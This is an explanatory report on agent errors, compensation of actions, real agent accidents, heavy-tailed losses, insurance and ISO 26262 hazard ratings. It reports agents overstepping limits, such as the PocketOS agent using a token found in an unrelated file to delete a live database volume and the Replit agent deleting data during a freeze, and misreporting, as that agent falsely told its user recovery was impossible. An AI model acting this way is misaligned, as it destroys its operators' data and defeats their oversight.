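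Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent message. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call an email compensable because the sender can send a correction. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, put an erroneous notification in the same category, but add that a cancellation note counteracts the message without guaranteeing a rollback. Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

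The disagreement is mostly about what has to be put right. A prompt correction repairs nearly all the damage from an email that gave the wrong time for a meeting, but none of the damage from one that contained the customer list, because the list was accurate. An email tool can send either message, so no single label fits it. If a system has to label the tool before the message's contents are available, Waghmare and Sufi's label is safer.

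A more capable agent would make fewer mistakes, but it would be no better at taking back a message it had sent. Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it. If the action is irreversible, no algorithm can fully satisfy the new request. The proof follows almost directly from their definitions, so it mainly serves to state the limit precisely. Developers therefore have to change the tools or the order of the steps, for example by leaving the irreversible steps until last.

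### Compensation, from databases to agents

Computer scientists were working on compensation long before anyone built a software agent. A long database transaction holds on to parts of the database while it runs, so shorter ones have to wait. To address this, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting the long transaction into a *saga*, a sequence of smaller transactions that can interleave with other transactions. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions "amend a partial execution".

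Take an agent that books a flight, then a hotel, then a rental car. Write *T* for a step and *C* for the action that compensates for it. If the car booking *T*₃ fails, the sequence is

*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ fails, *C*₂, *C*₁

The agent cancels the hotel before the flight because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The result is acceptable, but it isn't the same as if the agent had never booked anything. The airline may keep a fee, and another traveler may have seen a full plane and taken the train while the agent held the last seat. Sagas are fast because they let others see and act on unfinished work, which is also why they cannot guarantee a return to the original state.

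In an ordinary saga, a programmer knows the steps in advance and writes a compensating action for each, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. *POLAR* (2026), which proposes a way to block risky tool calls, describes two systems that address this problem. SagaLLM (2025) writes the compensating actions when it plans the work. STRATUS (2026) gives a separate undo agent a running list of what the system has done.

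*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that logs every tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it and then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it uses the log to compensate for every completed step in reverse order. It looks for each compensating action, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", first in the developer's settings, then in the tool's description, and finally by querying a language model.

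Perera and colleagues tested whether an agent could undo its own actions. The agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking was rigged to fail, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. An ordinary agent failed all three attempts, even with instructions on how to recover. SagaLLM succeeded once and RAC twice. When the team repeated the test with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed all three times. These are too few runs to rank the systems, especially since the team had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it. Still, the systems often failed at the simple task of cancelling two bookings.

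Compensation can also run out of control. On another task, with its usual limits removed, SagaLLM performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. In a simulation this wastes computing time, but with real airlines each compensation would be another action somebody might have to sort out.

The most important limit of RAC is that when it finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is wrong for an email containing the customer list, which has no compensation because its effect is permanent. Perera and colleagues explain that harmless actions, such as printing a line of text, also have no compensation, and raising an error each time would block them. They leave a better solution to future research.

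Waghmare and Sufi instead treat any unrecognized tool as irreversible. In their replay of 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, and only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without a request. People who approve requests all day may stop reading them. A simpler rule that asked before every change would have interrupted almost as often, so most of this burden comes from asking about changes at all. Even so, silently assuming that an email can be taken back can do far more harm than a needless question about printing, which takes a few seconds to answer.

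Compensation gets harder when the work is spread over several machines or agents. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues observe that many developers can write a saga but few get it right when the server crashes. If it crashes after canceling the hotel but before canceling the flight, the restarted program has to determine which booking was already canceled. They recommend *durable execution*, which records the progress of each step so that the remaining compensations still run.

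If the agent has given parts of the job to sub-agents, the order to undo must reach all of them, as *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) points out. A sub-agent that doesn't receive it may keep booking airport transfers for a canceled trip. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, adds that several agents working at once may have to coordinate their compensations, because one may already have built on what another is about to cancel. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for checking and repairing workflows, partly addresses this by refusing any compensation that would leave a valid record depending on a canceled one. It also keeps the canceled records so people can still see what happened. These safeguards apply only to records inside the system, so they can't undo the effect on a customer who has already read one.

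A good undo button may encourage carelessness. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* argues that when most of a job becomes very easy to reverse, people and agents start to treat the irreversible parts differently. To try to prevent this, Yang and colleagues designed TaskVM, an interface for supervising agents, to mark the steps it cannot reverse and offer no undo for them. In their benchmark, TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of the 6 trials that called for it. Two comparison agents, which had no command for restoring anything, never restored it, one in 3 trials and the other in 5.

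### Is a death not worse?

A car crash can kill someone, while a file that an agent deletes can usually be restored. On this view, irreversible harm is a greater concern with cars than with agents.

A death is worse than almost any leak. Money paid to the family is compensation in the strict sense used here, because it offsets some of the consequences without reversing the death. Most of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry only read data, and a company with good backups can repair much of what the others do. But of the 203 tools that change something, the registry lists only 31 as restorable.

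Irreversibility is also different from severity, and Waghmare and Sufi treat them separately. A birthday greeting sent to the wrong address can't be taken back, but it is harmless. If an agent switches off a hospital's ventilation, anyone can switch it back on, but a patient may die if it stays off for ten minutes.

Both fields have irreversible harm, and in road traffic it is often graver. But copied data can be used by other people to cause further harm. An injury can get worse, and the pain and medical bills may last for decades, but nobody can use the injury to hurt someone else. A stranger who has the customer list can defraud a customer with it, keep it, and sell it to ten others who can do the same. When a car hits two pedestrians, the number of people it has struck is settled within seconds, whereas after an agent leaks 4,000 names and addresses, perhaps nobody suffers on the first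 day, and the eventual number of victims depends on what strangers do over several years.

Whoever obtains leaked files may decide to do nothing with them, and many are never misused, whereas a broken leg is certain harm. Some leaked information also becomes less useful over time. A bank replaces a card number, and a company's secret quarterly results lose most of their value to a thief on the day the company publishes them. But a date of birth or a medical history stays useful for life. Two leaks with the same number of records can therefore remain dangerous for very different lengths of time.

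A leak can also lead to a death. If the customer list includes the new address of someone hiding from a violent former partner, deleting the file from the company's server does not make that person safe, and they may have to move again.

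## How far has damage spread in practice, and how large could losses become?

In the best-known accidents so far, an agent deleted data belonging to the organization using it, and the organization often recovered the data. These accidents were far milder than the worst outcomes in the branching calculation, where one effect can reach thousands of systems. But only a few of the accidents have good first-hand accounts, and a few mild cases are weak evidence of how bad a rare one could be.

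### Three agent accidents and a disputed one

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a service that builds software from plain-language instructions, deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. It also served as the test database, so a command the agent ran during development affected the real records. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion happened during a freeze on all changes.

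The agent then falsely told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that recovery was impossible. As The Stack pointed out, Replit's guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. SaaStr got its data back, and the damage did not spread beyond the company. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports a loss of around 100 hours of Lemkin's work, but SaaStr says 100 hours was the time already spent building the app, so the actual delay is unclear.

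The PocketOS accident affected more than one organization. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a credential mismatch during a routine job in the company's test environment. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane, the founder, writes that the agent found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database and the backups in the same volume. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete anything.

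On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of those customers. PocketOS restored its database from a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer clients were still being billed although their accounts were missing from the restored database. Crane expected that problem alone to take weeks to fix.

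Crane wrote all this about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered all of it, Abdelwahab reports for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. An April 27 post by Crane, included in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), confirms the recovery.

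Secondary reports make this sequence less clear. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, mentions the recovery but repeats the outage figure. Crane's 30-hour figure was the time spent waiting for an answer from Railway. The rental firms were working again by then, with gaps in their records.

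The third accident affected only one project but permanently destroyed much more of its victim's data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, which relays a TechRadar report, describes an agent that was repairing software for analyzing stock options. While rebuilding a test environment, the agent mistook Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere, for ordinary folders. It followed them to the live files and deleted about 48,000 of those files in under two minutes. It also damaged the project's code repository so badly that the file history was unrecoverable. Developers on Reddit criticized the lack of a remote backup.

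The disputed case is the loss of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, repeated a claim by the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose unnamed sources blamed an AI agent that the production company had given access to its server. The deletion wiped out hundreds of days of work, according to the Aftonbladet report summarized in Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026). The broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found that human error and a failed backup caused the loss and that no AI was involved, as Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. TV4 has a reputation to protect, but a named executive's account of an investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources, so this case should not count as an agent accident.

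| Case | Who it affected | Time to recover | What was lost in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | SaaStr | Not published | Working time |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | PocketOS, car rental firms and their customers | About three days | A weekend's normal business, and time spent correcting bills |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | One software project | No recovery of the file history | The file history, and any files without another copy |
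| Television edit, October 2026 (no AI, according to TV4) | The producer and the broadcaster | Months, with the premiere moved to 2027 | The finished edit, but not the raw footage |

The amount of data deleted is a poor measure of the harm. PocketOS lost one volume for three days and recovered everything, but its accident disrupted the most people because other businesses depended on that volume every morning. Losses were permanent only where no untouched copy existed, as was also true of the television edit, which a person apparently deleted.

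Damage has spread further when agents were attacking, as in the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, but such attacks are a poor guide to how far damage from an office accident would spread.

### Why nobody can calculate an accident rate

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the amount of use. US road-safety officials have police reports of accidents and estimates of miles driven, but no count of accidents or measure of use exists for agents.

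Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells software for controlling what agents can do with data, so its count should be treated as preliminary until someone checks it. Even if every case were genuine, the count would not give a rate, because nobody has published the number of tasks the agents performed. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if the cases occurred over a million tasks, or one in 5.3 million if they occurred over a billion.

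The count of accidents is also incomplete. In the blog post *Poll*, the programmer Sutter mentions regularly hearing from people in different companies and industries about agents that deleted live data or caused outages. Most companies have little reason to publicize such accidents. Those that become public tend to be sudden, dramatic and easy to describe, such as the loss of a whole database. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes a typical case in which a user asked an agent to clear out a project folder and lost 700 GB from the rest of a laptop. An agent that gives wrong refunds for three months without anyone noticing may never appear in any collection of accidents.

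Other errors push the count up. A famous accident can appear in dozens of articles, so someone compiling cases from the news may count it twice. Any list compiled in the week before TV4's denial would have included the television edit. A victim's account can also overstate the final loss if it predates the recovery, as Crane's did.

Investigators may struggle to establish what happened after an agent causes damage. An article from the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for people who price insurance, discusses an agent that irreversibly deleted the inbox of a director at Meta. Reconstructing what the agent had done and why was not straightforward, because the records were thin and it would not necessarily behave the same way twice.

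Trends in published incidents are hard to interpret for the same reasons. The Washington think tank CSIS's report *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a tally of 362 AI incidents in 2025, 55% more than in 2024. Agents may have become more dangerous, but people also used AI much more in 2025, and journalists paid more attention to its failures. CSIS recommends a national incident database modeled on the one for aviation. This would improve the count of accidents, but calculating an accident rate would also require measuring how much people use agents.

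### When a few events dominate the total

Even a reliable accident rate doesn't measure how large the worst accident could be. How much that matters depends on the distribution of losses. In a *thin-tailed* distribution, very large losses are so rare that no single event changes the total much, so the average of past losses is a good guide to next year's total. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, a few events can account for most of the total, and the past average can be badly misleading because the largest loss may not have happened yet.

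Harm that multiplies can produce a heavy tail of losses under ordinary conditions. Suppose an agent at the subscription company makes an error that costs $150 on the first day, and each evening there is a 50% chance that somebody finds and stops it. A steady error, like the wrong refund rule, costs another $150 every day, while an error that spreads from system to system doubles the total loss every day.

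| The error lasts into | Chance | Total loss, steady error | Total loss, spreading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Certain | $150 | $150 |
| Day 2 | 1 in 2 | $300 | $300 |
| Day 11 | 1 in 1,024 | $1,650 | $153,600 |
| Day 21 | About 1 in a million | $3,150 | $157 million |

The steady error costs $300 on average. The spreading error has no finite average. It stops on day *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ, having cost 150 × 2ⁿ⁻¹ dollars, so every possible day adds the same amount to the average:

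(1/2ⁿ) × 150 × 2ⁿ⁻¹ = $75

In reality, losses are always limited by what there is to lose. If the company has only $1 million to lose, a spreading error costs about $1,100 on average. But three quarters of spreading errors cost no more than $300, as steady ones do. Someone who had seen only a few of each could not tell them apart by their cost, and people reading about SaaStr and PocketOS are in roughly the same position.

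Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues made a similar argument in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), a paper mainly about genetically modified crops. They answered the objection that people accept risk every time they cross a road by arguing that road deaths are thin-tailed across a population. One pedestrian's death does not cause other pedestrians to die, and it may make some of them more careful. But harm that multiplies can reach a great many victims before anyone has learned from the first. A long record of small losses is therefore reassuring about roads but much less so about risks that spread.

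Taleb and colleagues reserve the precautionary principle for risks of total ruin, such as the collapse of an ecosystem. An agent deleting a database falls far short of that, so their case for banning a technology until its makers prove it safe does not carry over. Their statistical point does, but it depends on how harm spreads, not on whether the machine is a vehicle or a software agent. The robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco and Wuhan did not fail independently, while an agent confined to one private folder cannot spread harm.

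### Road crashes and data breaches

Road deaths fit a thin-tailed distribution well. In 2022, about one in 13,000 fatal crashes in the United States killed eight or more people.

In *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2010), Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette found that, for large breaches of personal records, the chance of exposing more than *V* records is proportional to *V*⁻⁰·⁷. A tenfold larger breach is therefore only about five times rarer. Among breaches of at least 100,000 records, about one in five exposes a million or more, and about one in 25 exposes ten million or more.

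A distribution with an exponent below 1 has no finite average. In a long series of such breaches, the total number of exposed records averages only about 3.3 times, or 1/(1 − 0.7) times, the number in the largest breach, however many smaller ones there are. No single crash accounts for anywhere near as large a share of a year's road deaths.

The pattern cannot continue forever, because there are only so many people whose records can leak. Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest found a milder tail in *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016). They fitted a decade of US breaches with a lognormal distribution, which has a finite average, and concluded that breaches had not become larger or more frequent. The ever bigger breaches in the headlines were chance results of a heavy-tailed distribution. The two studies disagree about how extreme the tail is, but in both, a few large breaches matter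 far more than a few large crashes do.

Cyber losses are only a proxy for losses from agents. Most of the major ones involve an attacker who picks valuable targets and adapts when a defense works. An agent that makes a mistake is not trying to do damage, which could make agent losses smaller. But an agent often has legitimate access to the systems it harms, and thousands of copies may make the same mistake in the same hour. The number of exposed records is also a poor measure of financial loss, and deaths are a different kind of loss from either. The comparison shows that harm done through software can have a heavy tail, but it doesn't establish the size or shape of the tail for agents.

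The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 may be a closer parallel than a hack, because nobody intended it. A faulty update from the security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. CSIS uses the outage to illustrate how one defect in a widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once.

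### What insurers can and cannot pool

Insurers have money at stake in the shape of the tail, so their behavior is a useful test. Motor insurance works because most crashes are independent. Take an insurer with 100,000 drivers, each of whom has a 5% chance of making a $5,000 claim in a given year. It expects 5,000 claims and a bill of $25 million. How far the bill typically strays from that depends on the number of customers *n*, the chance of a claim *p*, and the correlation *ρ* between any two customers' claims:

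typical deviation, as a share of the expected bill = √[ ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (1/*n* + *ρ*(1 − 1/*n*)) ]

If the claims are independent, *ρ* is 0 and the deviation is 1.4%. A small safety margin covers that, and adding customers reduces the deviation further. With a correlation of 0.01, the deviation is 44%, and adding a million customers barely reduces it. With a correlation of 1, the insurer pays nothing in 19 years out of 20 and $500 million in the other.

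Accumulation risk is the danger that a single event will cause losses for many policyholders at once. Motor insurers face some of this risk, since a hailstorm can dent thousands of parked cars in an afternoon, but the damage is limited to one region. A fault in an AI model could affect customers running agents on it anywhere.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks AI risks against six conditions for private insurance, including that losses are independent and that the maximum loss is bounded. The risk of a model making false statements meets all six. Dependence on a few model providers violates the independence and maximum-loss conditions, because one provider's failure could cause claims from many insurers' customers at once. The paper also compares 26 insurance products, policy extensions and exclusions, and finds none that publicly offers cover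 for such accumulated losses. The comparison relies on public descriptions, so the contracts may differ.

Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon makes the same distinction. In his view, the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not a failure at a model provider that causes a thousand losses at once. An insurer can survive one very expensive accident if its other customers are unaffected.

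According to Tom's Hardware, the insurers AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have each sought permission to exclude AI-related claims. Berkley's exclusion would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could rule out a claim even if AI played only a small part. AIG told regulators it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. Chubb covers some AI incidents, but not events that could affect many customers at once. US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to a news report that CSIS cites.

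These requests are better evidence of uncertainty than of coming disasters, because an insurer that cannot estimate a risk has good reason to exclude it even if the risk later proves small. CSIS emphasizes the range of AI losses, from 812 Canadian dollars for wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for a settlement by Anthropic. These losses came from different kinds of failure, although CSIS attributes them to the same kind. The settlement concerned copyright, and another loss, of $25 million, came from criminals who used a deepfake to deceive an employee. None of CSIS's four examples is an accident in which an agent took a harmful action through its tools, so the range is a poor estimate of the largest losses agents could cause.

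The largest figure in the debate is around $100 billion in direct losses from a severe AI event. It comes from a scenario, not a forecast, by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. Rosanes reports the scenario in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC's report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, warns that agents' capabilities are growing faster than their reliability, and that reliance on a few model providers could lead to correlated losses. AIUC also estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may come from ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude them. Critics note that AIUC profits if companies buy special cover for AI.

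NHTSA estimated the economic cost of US road crashes in 2019 at $340 billion. Insurers can cope with their share because it arrives as millions of separate claims and changes little from year to year. The AIUC scenario, by contrast, is a single event that would cost $100 billion, more than six times the entire global cyber insurance market, which Munich Re estimated at nearly $15 billion in 2025. The September 11 attacks caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, which led insurers to restrict terrorism cover until governments stepped in.

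Cyber insurers are calmer. Serene Davis, QBE's head of cyber insurance, calls AI a "risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk" in Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE's cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. According to Claims Journal, most cyber insurers are clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions.

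This is compatible with the exclusions. Many of them are for general liability policies, which insurers never designed for software failures, while cyber insurers already deal with stolen data and crashed systems. Davis may well be right that agents mostly cause familiar kinds of loss. But cyber risk had a heavy tail before agents existed, and amplifying it would not make extreme losses less likely. Even in the cyber market, some executives are discussing exclusions for events in which one model contributes to losses at many organizations.

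Davis's assurance also leaves out losses that are not conventional cyber incidents. Cyber policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in, but an agent can do damage with access its owner gave it. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters that the harder claims are those with no conventional attacker and possibly no unauthorized use of credentials. In one such accident, Replit's agent deleted SaaStr's records.

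## How does ISO 26262 rate a vehicle hazard, and which of its ratings fail for agents?

Carmakers use ISO 26262 to decide how rigorously they must engineer a vehicle's electronics. Engineers rate each hazard's severity, exposure and controllability, then combine the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The driving automation levels have no severity rating to adapt for agents. ISO 26262 does, but under its rules, an agent that emails thousands of private records to strangers has caused no harm.

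### From a malfunction to an ASIL

The procedure appears in Part 3 of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), which ISO now lists as due for revision. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for NHTSA, applied the 2011 edition to a system that keeps a car in its lane:

1. **Name the malfunctions.** The team listed 24 functions of the system and combined each with prompts such as "more than intended" and "incorrect direction". This produced 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could endanger someone. With the help of a second method, the team condensed them into five hazards, such as steering too far and leaving the lane.
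2. **Place each hazard in a driving situation.** The team used 48 situations, which differed in speed, type of road, whether the driver was maneuvering and whether pedestrians were present.
3. **Rate the combination.** For each hazard and situation, the team worked out the likely crash. It then rated how badly the crash would injure people, how common the situation is, and whether anyone could avoid the harm.
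4. **Look up the ASIL.** A hazard can have different ASILs in different situations, and the worst one counts.

Engineers then write a safety goal for the hazard, such as preventing excessive steering, and design the system to meet it with the rigor the ASIL requires.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
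| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable: at least 90% of drivers or others can avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability: 1–10% of operating time | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | No such class | High probability: over 10% of operating time | No such class |

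Engineers often rate severity using the Abbreviated Injury Scale, on which 1 is a minor injury and 6 is the most severe. A hazard is S1 if the chance of any injury on the scale is above 10%, S2 if the chance of an injury of grade 3 or higher is above 10%, and S3 if the chance of grade 5 or 6 is above 10%.

The standard contains a table for combining the ratings, but Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, gives a shortcut. If none of the ratings is zero, add the three numbers:

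*S* + *E* + *C* = 7, 8, 9 or 10 gives ASIL A, B, C or D

A lower sum, or a zero in any rating, means the hazard needs only ordinary quality management. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, 18 are in this category, and only one is ASIL D.

According to Schildbach, ASIL D sets a target of at most 10 dangerous random hardware failures per billion hours of operation, and ASIL B and C set a target of at most 100. Software doesn't wear out or fail at random, so its ASIL mainly determines how rigorously the team must specify, write and check it.

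### A car that brakes for no reason

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway, 20 m apart, when a fault makes the front car brake as hard as it can, at 7 m/s². The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. By then, the front car has slowed by 7 × 1.5 = 10.5 m/s, or 38 km/h. If both cars then brake equally hard, that difference in speed remains until they collide.

*SAFARI* (2026), which tests how well language models perform hazard analysis, uses a simple rule for severity. A speed difference of at least 30 km/h is S3, 15 to 30 km/h is S2, and anything smaller is S1. The collision is therefore S3. Motorway driving takes up more than 10% of operating time, so exposure is E4. The driver behind can't stop in time, and the driver in front can't release the brakes, so controllability is C3. The three ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D.

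Changing one rating at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Change to the example | S | E | C | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| The driver behind reacts in 0.8 seconds and still crashes, but at a difference of 20 km/h | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | ASIL C |
| The fault can occur only on motorways at night, 5% of driving time | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Traffic is sparse, and at least 90% of drivers behind leave enough room to stop | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | ASIL C |
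| The cars touch so gently that nobody is hurt | 0 | 4 | 3 | Not used | Quality management |

Lowering any rating by one class lowers the ASIL by one letter, so a deadly hazard can get a low grade. For example, a fault that could kill someone (S3) gets no ASIL if the situation is very rare (E1) and most drivers could avoid the crash (C2), because the ratings add up to 6. Becker and colleagues stress that such a hazard is just as severe, but rarer or easier to control.

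The ratings also involve judgment. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* says the numerical thresholds are guidance rather than requirements and leave engineers much discretion. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes another common method of rating severity, which uses crash statistics to estimate injuries from each vehicle's own change in speed. If the two cars in the motorway collision had equal mass and moved on together, each would change speed by only about 19 km/h, so this method might give a lower rating than S3. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists some kinds of unwanted braking under ASIL D and others under ASIL C.

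Simple rules don't reproduce expert judgment well. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the rules in *SAFARI* scored 0.171 for the final ASIL, and the best language model scored 0.261. An agent version of the procedure would probably face the same difficulty, and its raters wouldn't have decades of crash statistics to guide them.

### Severity stops at bodily injury

Now suppose the subscription company's agent has to email the accounts team a file containing the names, home addresses and payment histories of 4,000 customers. The agent picks the wrong mailing list and sends the file to 10,000 newsletter readers.

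In ISO 26262, "harm" means physical injury or damage to people's health. Schildbach notes that this excludes damage to property. Class S0 covers any damage that engineers cannot classify as safety-related. The leak injures nobody directly, so it is S0 whether the file holds four records or four million, and it needs only ordinary quality management, whatever its exposure and controllability.

The leak would still be S0 under ISO 21448, which an engineer might argue applies instead because the agent's software may have worked as designed. For evaluating risk, ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262, according to Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) in *Risk Management Core*.

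A better objection is that a leak can lead to an injury, as it could for the customer hiding from a violent former partner. Suppose each of the 4,000 customers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a life-threatening injury because of the leak. For any one customer, that is far below the 10% threshold, so the rating is S0. But the chance that at least one customer suffers such an injury is

1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

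which would make the leak S3. The result depends on whether engineers rate the risk to each person or to the whole group, and the standard's injury thresholds are a reference for single injuries. On the road, the two approaches seldom differ this much, because a crash can reach only a few people.

The top of the scale has a similar problem, because a crash that will probably kill one person and one that will probably kill twenty are both rated S3. This loses little information about cars, since most fatal crashes kill only one person, but it loses more about buses. *Functional Safety Research Considerations for Heavy Vehicles* (Kellom, Monfalcone and Pape, 2020) reported that the revision extending the standard to trucks and buses would keep the same three ratings and add new examples. For agents, the number of people affected may be the most important fact about an error, and a scale with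 a fixed top class cannot represent it.

Some safety researchers want a broader definition of harm even for vehicles. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from incidents in which robotaxis caused trouble without hitting anyone. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, although nobody definitively showed that any of them injured a person. Koopman and Widen propose defining a loss as any adverse outcome, including damage to property, the environment or society. Their definition of risk also covers patterns of losses and losses that occur together. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, already counts property damage as a loss.

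Under the broader definition, the leaked file would count as a loss. But Koopman and Widen offer their definitions as the start of a discussion. They do not divide losses into classes, so an engineer still could not use the definitions to tell whether leaking 4,000 addresses is worse than breaking someone's arm.

### Exposure measures time, not people

In ISO 26262, exposure is the probability of being in a situation where a particular malfunction would be dangerous. This differs from the everyday sense in which the leak "exposed" 4,000 people. Engineers can look up typical values in tables, such as those of the German Association of the Automotive Industry. Becker and colleagues, for example, rated fast driving on a divided highway as E4 because it makes up more than 10% of operating time.

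If the agent sends the customer file once a year and the task takes ten minutes, it spends far less than 1% of its working time in that situation, so its exposure rating is E2 at most. Even if severity and controllability were both 3, the ratings would add up to at most 8, which is ASIL B. An agent that emailed one customer's record at a time, all day, would be rated E4 and could reach ASIL D.

The lower rating for the yearly task is partly right, because the agent has fewer opportunities to make the mistake, but a single mistake still leaks every record. On the road, one crash can do only limited harm, so the frequency of a dangerous situation is a reasonable guide to the expected harm. For the agent, the rating would also have to include how much harm each mistake could do.

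Exposure also leaves out how many systems share a fault. A car that spends a fifth of its time on motorways is rated E4 whether its maker has sold one or a million. An agent's exposure rating would likewise be the same whether one copy or 50 worked from the same wrong mailing list. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require engineers to add up the risks of separate hazards or examine how those hazards are related. Carmakers generally check that no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk.

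Nor does exposure count the time after the agent's ten-minute task, when newsletter readers can still forward the file.

### Controllability needs someone who can react

Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. They may be the driver, passengers or people near the vehicle. In the motorway example, the driver behind might brake or swerve.

The controllability rating becomes a problem once a car no longer needs an attentive driver. Becker and colleagues rated a sudden loss of lane centering as ASIL B at Level 1, and also at Level 2 if the driver was paying attention. They rated it ASIL D at Level 2 if the driver was distracted, and at every higher level. The ratings for three of the other four hazards rose in the same way, and the fourth was ASIL D throughout. At S3 and E4, a rise from ASIL B to ASIL D means that controllability changed from C1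 to C3.

The study found no clear guidance in the standard for rating controllability at Levels 4 and 5, where a car may have no steering wheel or pedals, so it assumed C3 for all such cars. Schildbach likewise expects the rating to rise to C3 at Level 3 and above. Koopman and Widen call controllability "potentially problematic" for vehicles without a crew.

Rating every hazard C3 is cautious and easy to defend, since nobody in the car can intervene. But the rating then no longer distinguishes one hazard from another. It also means many more hazards get an ASIL, because 9 of the 12 non-zero combinations of severity and exposure get one at C3, compared with only 3 at C1.

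The driver also helped to define how much risk was acceptable. Salem and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 sets no explicit limit on acceptable risk. Up to Level 2, engineers could use human driving as a reference, provided the driver could overrule the system. That reference no longer works from Level 3 upward. Anyone applying the ASIL sum to agents would therefore also need a new reason to draw the line between ordinary quality management and ASIL A at 7.

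### Rebuilding controllability for driverless cars

In June 2026, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed a way to rate controllability without a driver. Three of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, which belongs to Daimler Truck, though they write in a personal capacity. They split controllability into two parts:

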